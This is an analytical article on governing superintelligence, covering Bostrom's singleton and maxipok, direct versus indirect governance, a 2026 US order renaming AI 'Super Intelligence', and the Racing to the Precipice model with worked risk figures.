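# Governing superintelligence through indirect and international institutions

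## Direct control and indirect governance of superintelligence

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it roughly this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and this is still the usual definition in the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or better. Governing superintelligence means deciding, preferably before it exists, who may build it, how fast, under what safeguards and for whose benefit.

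Under direct control, one authority owns, runs or commands the development of advanced AI, as when a government nationalises its AI laboratories. Under indirect governance, authorities steer development through intermediaries, incentives, ownership or rules that others carry out. For example, a government might license AI laboratories, buy shares in them or restrict their supply of chips.

### Existential risk and the singleton

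Much of the case for governing superintelligence at world level rests on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorted such risks into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which means having close to the maximum feasible capabilities. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly forfeits most of the value it could have had. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later permanently loses them. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but that these estimates relied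 heavily on subjective judgement.

Governments can themselves cause some of the catastrophes in this classification. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and he notes that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. An authority that averts extinction could therefore still bring about an existential catastrophe. The concept of existential catastrophe also rests partly on a value judgement. Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but calling a future "flawed" requires some standard, so states that agree about the first two may well disagree about the rest.

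A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers rewarded each other for keeping it.

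All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as a dangerous arms race. The drawback is that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does. In a world of many states, a badly run country loses ground to competitors, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reformers. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would lack these correctives.

A singleton is distinct from direct control. A government that commands its country's only AGI project exercises direct control, but it is not a singleton if a rival state can run its own project. A body of rules that every state followed and helped enforce might be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even if nobody commanded any laboratory. Choosing indirect governance therefore does not determine how centralised the world becomes.

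### "Super intelligence" in American official usage

Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not just superintelligence. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

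The order changes only the name. Section 3, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "SI" the same meaning as artificial intelligence in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the statute covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual setting. An ordinary spam filter meets this definition. In the field, superintelligence means a theoretical stage beyond AGI at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

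A different legal definition may follow. The President's science adviser had 60 days, until late November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining the new term in federal law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statute, and that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. Trump's statements have gone further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and in late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) adds that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

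Institutions that matter for governance already use the new name. The United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in September (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three concern AI in general, so their names are not evidence that anyone is negotiating about machines that surpass humans. The confusion could do damage in a legal text, because a ban on "superintelligence" that used the order's definition would also outlaw spam filters.

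### What direct control would look like

The best-known national version is a "Manhattan project for AI", named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, attributes the current form of the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published it in 2024. In this version, the United States leads one project and competes with a similar one in China. The global version is a single project under the United Nations or a new world body. Joint projects, in which several states own and govern one AGI effort together, fall between the two.

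Bostrom objects to national and global AGI projects for different reasons. A US project would shut out roughly 96 per cent of the world's population, and even Americans might have little say in it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not know while he was Vice President. A UN project would be more inclusive, but the states and investors whose power and money it would need have little reason to support it. It would probably be slow and would have to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, no international organisation ran a frontier AGI project, and no national government was publicly known to run one.

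Politics since then has made the global version look less likely. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, a position that would rule out many indirect arrangements as well as a world agency.

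Direct control has one serious argument in its favour, which is speed. Regulations take time to make, so if AI passed through the human range to superintelligence within a short period, rules that others carry out might arrive too late. Bostrom accepts this and compares the situation to a military campaign, which nobody can manage by issuing regulatory codes. He stops short of nationalisation and proposes regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials who work inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. The argument supports giving discretion to competent people close to the work, but it does not show that the state must own the laboratory. A slow or badly informed ministry would face the same problem with its own project.

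Direct control and indirect governance overlap in practice. The US government typically has no ownership stake in defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, yet it is their main buyer, issues their security clearances, controls what they may share with foreigners and places its own employees in their facilities. It can also compel them to put its orders first. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable to nationalisation than defence firms, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people. Those who prefer indirect governance have to consider what would stop the host government from taking over an AGI company once the stakes rise.

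### Four meanings of "indirect"

Writers on this subject use "indirect" for at least four different things, and only two of them concern who governs AI development.

"Direct" and "indirect" can describe ways of mitigating risk. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that humanity can reduce some small existential risks directly, such as those from asteroids, or indirectly, by building resilience and reserves that would help people survive a range of extreme scenarios. He thought it more important to build the capacity to deal with the larger risks he expected later in the century, which would require collective wisdom, foresight about technology and the ability to mobilise a strong, globally coordinated response. His distinction concerns whether an effort acts on the hazard itself or on society's ability to withstand it, not who gives the orders. A state that stocks food shelters by command mitigates risk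 indirectly through direct control, while a licensing law for AI laboratories acts directly on the hazard but is still indirect governance. The 2013 passage therefore doesn't particularly support governing AI indirectly, although its wording could suggest that it does.

Indirect normativity is a way of giving a superintelligence its values. Its designers specify a process by which the system works out its goals, instead of writing the goals down themselves. The standard example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which, roughly, the AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would act where those wishes agree. Bostrom discussed the approach at length in *Superintelligence*, but the motive for it already appears in his 2013 paper. There, a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes, and humanity still risks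 choosing one that seems best at the time but is dismally flawed. A process that corrects people's present mistakes about value would lower that risk. It would not settle who builds the machine, who picks the process or who checks the result, so a dictator could adopt it as readily as a treaty organisation could.

International-relations scholars such as Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use "indirect governance" to mean governing through intermediaries. A governor that lacks the reach or expertise to act on its target enlists a third party that has it. For example, a government might rely on chip suppliers to screen their customers.

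The last meaning of indirect governance is influence through ownership. In Bostrom's model of open global investment (OGI), companies that are widely open to foreign shareholders build AGI under a government framework. A foreign state that buys shares gains votes and a claim on profits, but it cannot give the company orders. Citizens may be a further step removed, holding a stake through a pension fund or pressing a government that in turn presses the company.

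### From the singleton to shared ownership

Bostrom's work on institutions began with the end state and worked back towards the present. He introduced the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, wrote them up in 2005 and published the note in a journal in 2006. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. As part of his case, he cited the writer Robert Wright on the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and multinational organisations. He listed ways a singleton might come about but did not recommend any of them.

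By 2013 he was focusing on humanity's path of development. He advised seeking a sustainable trajectory, one with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if it passes through unstable states. He thought that avoiding an arms race might require every state to take part, because a single defector could undo the benefit. But he also warned that imperfect institutions that tried to act on speculative dangers could become oppressive security bureaucracies and increase the total risk.

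*Superintelligence* applied both lines of thought to machine intelligence. Bostrom asked whether the first project to succeed could gain a lead large enough to form a singleton, and he argued that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. The 2025 OGI paper is much more concrete, dealing with share classes, property rights and corporate charters. Bostrom defends the model as a choice among imperfect options, to be compared with realistic alternatives. He says it is mainly for the period before full-fledged superintelligence, after which governance may need to change fundamentally.

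Most of the competing models come from people other than Bostrom. Besides Aschenbrenner's national project, Bostrom cites Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's work on a consortium modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Daan Juijn and colleagues wrote a 2024 report on a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The theory of intermediaries comes from political science and was developed independently of Bostrom.

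### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Superintelligence was still theoretical in late 2026, but less advanced AI was already in public service and worrying its developers. The US government had opened America.gov, a portal that answers citizens' questions with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and planned to add passport renewals and Medicare enrolment, as MeriTalk reported. OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new model at the last minute over safety concerns, according to a headline in Business Today. The executive order claims that frontier systems now do far more than automate discrete human skills, but this is weaker evidence because the government was trying to improve the technology's image. The rules lagged behind. The White House Accord, which sets controls and audits for frontier models, is voluntary. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*,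 two companion bills in Congress would halt training runs above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Both were still in committee after the November elections, when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Bostrom warns that a comprehensive international agency could take years or decades to build, and that governance structures will come under great strain as AI nears an intelligence explosion, a rapid escalation in its capabilities. Institutions meant to withstand that strain need to be in place beforehand.

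### The designer's task

Anyone designing or judging such an arrangement first needs an aim, because a plan that only prevents extinction may permit stagnation or a badly flawed future. They then need to understand why states that want safety still race, since an institution that does not address their reasons will not restrain them. The designer can then look for points of leverage, such as companies, regulators and chip suppliers, and choose between shared ownership, a joint project, a treaty that limits development, or some mixture. The parties will want to know whether the others comply and what happens if they do not. Someone must also find a forum in which the necessary states will negotiate, and terms they will accept. The last task is to keep the institution from failing through capture, incompetence or an excess of power that nobody can later take back.

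## Setting the aim: a sustainable trajectory

The sustainable trajectory that Bostrom recommended in 2013 is a suitable aim for an institution that governs AI. It leaves the choice of a long-term future to people who will understand the options better. Preventing extinction alone is too narrow an aim, while bringing about the best possible future is too ambitious, because people disagree about what that future would be and could all be wrong.

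### Why uncertainty favours keeping options open

Bostrom argues that people today may not know which outcomes would count as a great success for humanity, and may be unable even to imagine the best ones. This uncertainty gives them a reason to preserve "option value", the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until they know more. An existential catastrophe would destroy that benefit, so people with very different ideals share a reason to prevent one.

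Keeping options open only helps people who can use them, so Bostrom wants humanity to gain much more knowledge, sounder judgement, a much greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and far more technology and physical resources, all without corrupting its values. Technology and coordination expand what humanity can do. Knowledge and judgement let people predict what each option would bring, and good values make them likely to choose well.

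Humanity eventually needs technology, coordination and insight, but more of any one of them isn't necessarily good now. Bostrom pictures them as the three axes of a space. Humanity is near one corner, a safe region is at the far end, and dangerous regions lie in between, so the shortest route may be a bad one. A civilisation that acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination might make its own destruction certain. A strong world authority without enough insight could also do great damage by enforcing the same mistake everywhere.

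This argument's weakness is that it depends on who will hold the options. If a small group controls the future and cares little about getting it right, keeping its options open does little for anyone else. Bostrom rules this case out by stipulating uncorrupted values, but he admits that it is not obvious how to reach the state he describes.

### The rocket and the urn

Bostrom uses a rocket to illustrate the difference between a sustainable state and a sustainable trajectory. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time before wind and weather destroy it, and it can drift in space for a very long time. In midair, it is burning fuel and cannot stay where it is. The crew could reduce the thrust until the rocket hovers, which would let it stay in place longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It would be better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity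 is in midair too, but that nobody knows how fast to burn the fuel.

The rocket analogy counts against any plan that simply freezes the present, but it shows less than it seems to, because a hovering rocket always runs out of fuel, while how dangerous it is for humanity to wait depends on how large the other risks are and whether people use the time well.

The urn metaphor shows why technology can arrive too early. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn without seeing them first. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and has no feasible defence. In a large enough population, somebody will use any destructive power available, so a civilisation that draws a black ball while individuals can freely act on it will not last. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, but they happen to need fissile material that is rare and expensive to produce.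 Bostrom later developed the metaphor into his "vulnerable world hypothesis". He concluded that a civilisation that keeps drawing without effective global coordination, surveillance or control of hazardous information risks eventually drawing a black ball.

A footnote in the same paper warns that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would create serious existential risks of its own unless it had adequate safeguards.

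### Maxipok

Bostrom condenses the aim into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defends it mainly by the number of future lives at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people outright would.

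The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom argues that people who reject these assumptions can still have reason to prevent catastrophe, for instance because they see humanity's future as a shared project or feel a duty to pass on what they inherited. Ethical theories differ more on how much priority to give this. He calls maxipok a prima facie suggestion at best, since there are moral ends besides avoiding catastrophe.

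Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can eliminate existential risk, the worst case is extinction whatever people do. A follower of maximin would therefore choose whatever is best assuming the end is near, which Bostrom says amounts to partying as if there were no tomorrow. A follower of maxipok would choose the action most likely to avoid existential catastrophe of any kind. A treaty that cut the risk of an AI accident by three percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by four would fail this test.

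### A worked example

A decade of higher risk can reduce the total risk over two centuries, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe every year if it does not go through a transition. Its cumulative risk over 200 years is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33 per cent. Suppose instead that it goes through a transition with a 2 per cent risk a year for ten years, after which the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a year. The cumulative risk is then 1 − (0.98^10 × 0.9999^190), or about 20 per cent. If the risk during the transition is 5 per cent a year, the total rises to about 41 per cent, and avoiding the transition is safer. The two paths are equally risky when the risk during the transition is about 3.7 per cent a year.

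| Path | Risk after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put at 0.2% a year | 10% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| Ten years at 2%, then 0.01% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Ten years at 5%, then 0.01% | 40% | 41% | 41% | 42% |

The ranking also depends on how far ahead people look. If the transition carries a 2 per cent risk, staying put is safer for about the first 106 years, so a government that plans 50 years ahead would decline a transition that its citizens' great-grandchildren would want. If the risk is 5 per cent, staying put is safer for about 270 years.

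Small changes in the baseline risk also matter. Bostrom cites an informal poll of experts on catastrophic risk, published in 2008, whose median answer was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100, or slightly more than 0.2 per cent a year. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, staying put carries only an 18 per cent risk over 200 years and is better than the 2 per cent transition. The difference between these two figures, neither of which is a measurement, is enough to reverse the decision.

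The example assumes that danger will fall after the transition. If it stays at 0.2 per cent a year, the 2 per cent path ends with a total risk of about 44 per cent. A danger that never falls also undermines the astronomical numbers behind maxipok. At 0.2 per cent a year, humanity would survive about 500 more years on average, so averting one catastrophe adds centuries rather than a billion years. David Thorstad has claimed that extinction risk poses a major challenge to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, rejects that conclusion, but anyone who uses Bostrom's numbers still has to explain why the danger would fall.

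The example also leaves out a third option that may be better, which is to delay the transition temporarily. If humanity stayed put for 20 years and used that time to halve the danger of the transition, to 1 per cent a year, the total risk over 200 years would be about 15 per cent. A temporary delay can therefore be part of a sustainable trajectory, provided it makes the later steps safer.

Finally, a single annual risk figure does not distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. A stable world dictatorship might have almost no yearly risk of collapse, so a careless analyst would count it as a success, even though it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

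### Criteria for judging an institution

Nobody can tell from an institution's charter how probable an OK outcome is, so judging the institution requires more specific tests. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer a useful set in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016). Without choosing one ethical theory, they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift whatever policy a person already favours. They compare the result to a vector field, in which an arrow at every point shows a direction of movement. Two states might disagree about how much economic equality matters, for example, and still agree that it will matter more, or in a different form, once machines do most of the work. This makes the method well suited to international bargaining.

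They sort their criteria into four groups. The first is efficiency, meaning the size of the benefits available to everyone. A good path leads to safe superintelligence soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the gains. It encourages developers to use the best safety techniques, and it avoids needless chaos while institutions adapt. It also provides for "conditional stabilisation", meaning that somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. These measures might include forming a singleton, imposing intensive surveillance or suppressing dangerous knowledge.

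The condition in that last requirement matters because an institution with no emergency powers could do nothing about a black ball and would fail the test, but one that used them all the time would create the danger in Bostrom's footnote. That danger is one reason to consider making the powers temporary.

Allocation concerns who gets the benefits. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still share the risk from superintelligence, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the gains, a criterion they call universal benefit. They also want epsilon-magnanimity, a guaranteed minimum of generosity. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For an extremely rich state, going from giving nothing to giving 0.1 per cent could therefore matter much more than going from 1 per cent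 to 10 per cent. The last allocation criterion, continuity, guards against wealth and power becoming concentrated or changing hands at random.

Under the stricter common good principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Universal benefit requires only that everyone receive something, so a company could meet that standard by paying each person a small dividend and keeping control of everything else. The same company would probably fail the common good principle. The principle's weakness is that somebody has to decide which ideals are widely shared, so an institution that adopts it also needs a procedure for settling disputes about which ideals qualify.

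The population criteria concern digital minds, which are AI systems or simulated people whose interests might matter morally. The institution should prevent their mistreatment, which could be hard to notice because they might run inside a processor with no face or voice to show distress. It should also control how fast they multiply. If digital persons could vote and copy themselves, whoever could pay for the most copies would win elections. A single country can regulate both mistreatment and copying, but doing so could put it at a competitive disadvantage, since jurisdictions that allow exploitation would have cheaper digital workers.

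Process concerns how an institution reaches its decisions. Bostrom and colleagues expect familiar assumptions to fail, so decision-makers will need to reason from first principles, understand the technology and recognise when they have been wrong. Because events may also move faster than treaties can be negotiated, they suggest that it should be possible to change constitutions quickly and even to impose global arrangements. They also worry that AI could undermine consent, participation and accountability. For instance, if a machine could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's agreement to a deal would no longer show that the deal was fair.

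These last demands are in tension, because a body that can impose global rules within weeks will find it hard to consult the people who must live under them. The desiderata are not weighted, so they work best as a list of questions that any proposal has to answer. If two proposals do well on different questions, choosing between them is still a political decision.

### Whether anyone can apply the aim

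A sustainable trajectory is easier to define than to recognise. In *Operationalising sustainability*, Friederich and Symons (2022) examined whether sustainability can guide investment, as in official lists of "green" activities, and found a dilemma. Some definitions require people to preserve a stock of capital, such as a natural resource. Officials can measure the stock, but there is no reason to believe that preserving any particular stock will do the most for future welfare. Dynamic definitions, like Bostrom's, count an activity as sustainable if it steers development towards futures with high welfare or a low risk of catastrophe. These definitions capture what matters, but no replicable procedure can show which activities qualify.

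AI regulation has the same problem. A regulator can measure the computing power used in a training run, or count the serious incidents in a year or the data centres that inspectors have visited. A country could do well on all of these while its total risk rose, perhaps because developers had found ways to build dangerous systems with less computing power. Maxipok requires people to reduce the total risk, which nobody can measure.

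This is a good reason not to let an agency certify that a company or country is on a sustainable trajectory. A certificate would present a contested political judgement as a technical finding. *Operationalising sustainability* recommends using a few narrow measures, such as greenhouse gas emissions over a product's life cycle, instead of a comprehensive score. An AI institution could likewise publish narrow measures, explain why it thinks each one tracks the danger, and replace those that stop doing so. The broad aim would still help it decide what to measure and when a measure has failed. Many institutions pursue aims they cannot measure directly. A health ministry, for example, tracks infections and waiting times without having a single figure for a nation's health.

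### Survival and the quality of the future

Another criticism is that concern for the long term should not focus so heavily on catastrophe. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that people should try to improve the quality of the future if humanity survives, as well as the chance that it survives. The expected value of the future is roughly the probability of survival multiplied by how good the future would be. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 30 per cent of its potential value, the expected value is 24 per cent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points adds 3 points, whereas raising the quality of the future by ten points adds 8. If humanity is already likely to survive but unlikely to flourish, work on quality could be the better use of effort.

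Bostrom can partly reply that flawed realisation already counts as a failure under maxipok, even if nobody dies. But maxipok sorts outcomes into only two groups. If futures with 50 and 95 per cent of the possible value both count as OK, the rule gives no reason to prefer the better one, although the gap between them could be enormous.

Another reply, based on option value, is that people who avoid catastrophe and keep their options open can improve a mediocre future later, so the present generation need not settle everything. That holds only if early decisions don't become permanent. A charter that permanently fixed who owns superintelligence or how votes are distributed could lock in a mediocre outcome without causing anything Bostrom would call a catastrophe. MacAskill's criticism is therefore a reason for designers to examine irreversible terms closely, even in an institution that would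 probably keep humanity alive.

### Does Bostrom's 2026 paper change his advice?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, seems at first to reverse his earlier priorities. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the probability that everybody dies, x, is below about 97 per cent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), headed its item on the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

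The result depends on a different moral standard from the one behind maxipok. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist and excludes the generations who might live over billions of years to come. In the introduction to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had originally planned to analyse timing in terms of reducing existential risk as well, but left that for later work that might never get done.

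In a second model, developers can wait while safety work reduces the danger, and the best wait depends heavily on the standard applied. If p₀ is the initial risk, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best waiting time for existing people is (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, this is about nine years, and developers launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Under maxipok, with the same technology and the invented hazards from the worked example (0.2 per cent a year before launch and 0.01 per cent after), the best wait is about 32 years and the risk at launch falls below 2 per cent. Bostrom notes that, in theory, even very long delays can be best from the impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk. In 2013 he wrote that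 a delay of several million years would be brief in that context.

The paper therefore doesn't withdraw the advice to seek a sustainable trajectory, and Bostrom says the paper alone implies no particular policy. It develops one of the 2016 desiderata, that progress should come soon enough to help people now alive, and shows what they would lose from a long delay. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so states with different populations could want different timetables even if they agreed about the danger.

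The paper's most useful addition is its analysis of when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly towards AGI and then wait for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test how dangerous the system is, they do better to choose the launch date based on the results than to fix it in advance.

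A late pause requires stronger institutions than an early one, because somebody must be able to stop development when the technology is most valuable and competitors are close behind. Bostrom observes that a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but that current leads last only a few months. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move into secret or military projects, or to less cooperative states. Computing hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban, or leave behind a system of control that outlasts its purpose. Each of these outcomes would take humanity off a sustainable trajectory, so the case for a pause depends partly on who would run it and what would make them end it.

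## Why states that want safety still race

A government can want safe AI and still hurry to build it. It bears all the disadvantages of its own caution while the whole world shares the benefits, a mismatch Bostrom raised in his 2013 paper on existential risk. It may also fear a rival's success more than an accident. Also in 2013, Bostrom and two colleagues published a mathematical model of the race, and economists have since built others with different assumptions.

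### Safety as a public good

A public good, such as clean air, is something people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A lower risk of existential catastrophe is a public good for the whole world and for every later generation. People tend to supply too little of such goods because each can free-ride, enjoying the good while others provide it.

Suppose some AI safety measures would cost $150 billion and bring benefits worth $1 trillion, shared among countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States has about 26 per cent of world output, according to figures Bostrom uses, so it would gain $260 billion and should pay for the measures even if no other country helped. A country with 3 per cent of world output would gain $30 billion whether or not it contributed, so it would have little reason to contribute.

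The calculation changes if nine-tenths of the benefits go to people who are not yet born. People alive today would then gain only $100 billion in total, and even a world government would reject the measures if it cared only about its living citizens. Future generations might gladly pay for the measures, but they cannot contribute or vote.

Free-riding helps explain why states do too little for safety. For them to rush to build something dangerous, there must also be a reward for arriving first or a penalty for arriving second.

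### Agreements that one defector can void

Restraint in building AI is harder to supply than asteroid deflection, which one willing country could carry out for everyone. Every state that could build the dangerous system has to hold back, and a single defector can void the agreement. Suppose ten states sign a treaty, each has a 95 per cent chance of complying, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With twenty states it falls to 36 per cent. For ten states to have a 95 per cent chance of full compliance, each would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of complying.

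These figures are probably too pessimistic for AI. Few states could build a frontier system, and with only two such states the chance of full compliance is 90 per cent. Governments also watch each other and respond to the same inspections and threats, so they may tend to comply or defect together. That would bring the figure for ten states closer to 95 per cent. A breach also need not be fatal if inspectors detect it early enough for the other parties to respond.

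### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can trade safety for speed. The teams could be companies or states. The model has four quantities:

- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
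- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s, its skill minus its precautions, builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When μ is large, the most skilful team usually wins and cutting safety gains little, but when μ is small, a reckless team can overtake a much more skilful one.

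In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

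Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, while losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n. Equilibrium safety is therefore

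s = μ/(ne),

capped at 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams but leaves a 60 per cent risk for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own system dangerous, while its gain from cutting safety stays the same.

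All the teams would do better if they could agree to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* does not model bargaining, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on its model, includes a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams and full enmity, that payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.20 if all five kept full safety.

Such an agreement would not enforce itself, and it could fail even if neither team were reckless or ignorant. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 have promised each other full safety. If one secretly cuts its safety level to about 0.82, its chance of a safe win rises from 50 to 54 per cent, while its rival's falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent or so is the risk of disaster created by the cheating.

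Governments can do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, although they could steer research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They have more influence over enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bostrom later added that letting rival states buy shares in an AGI company might make them less willing to race.

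### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed races in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, its equilibrium safety is x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks. They are unlikely to win, so they give up little by cutting safety. Stronger teams cut theirs too, to stay ahead.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the lead determines the outcome. A runner-up that trails the leader by Δ in capability can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to do so if winning at that level would be worth no more to it than the leader's win, which means s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up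 a reason to overtake. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.1 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
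| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

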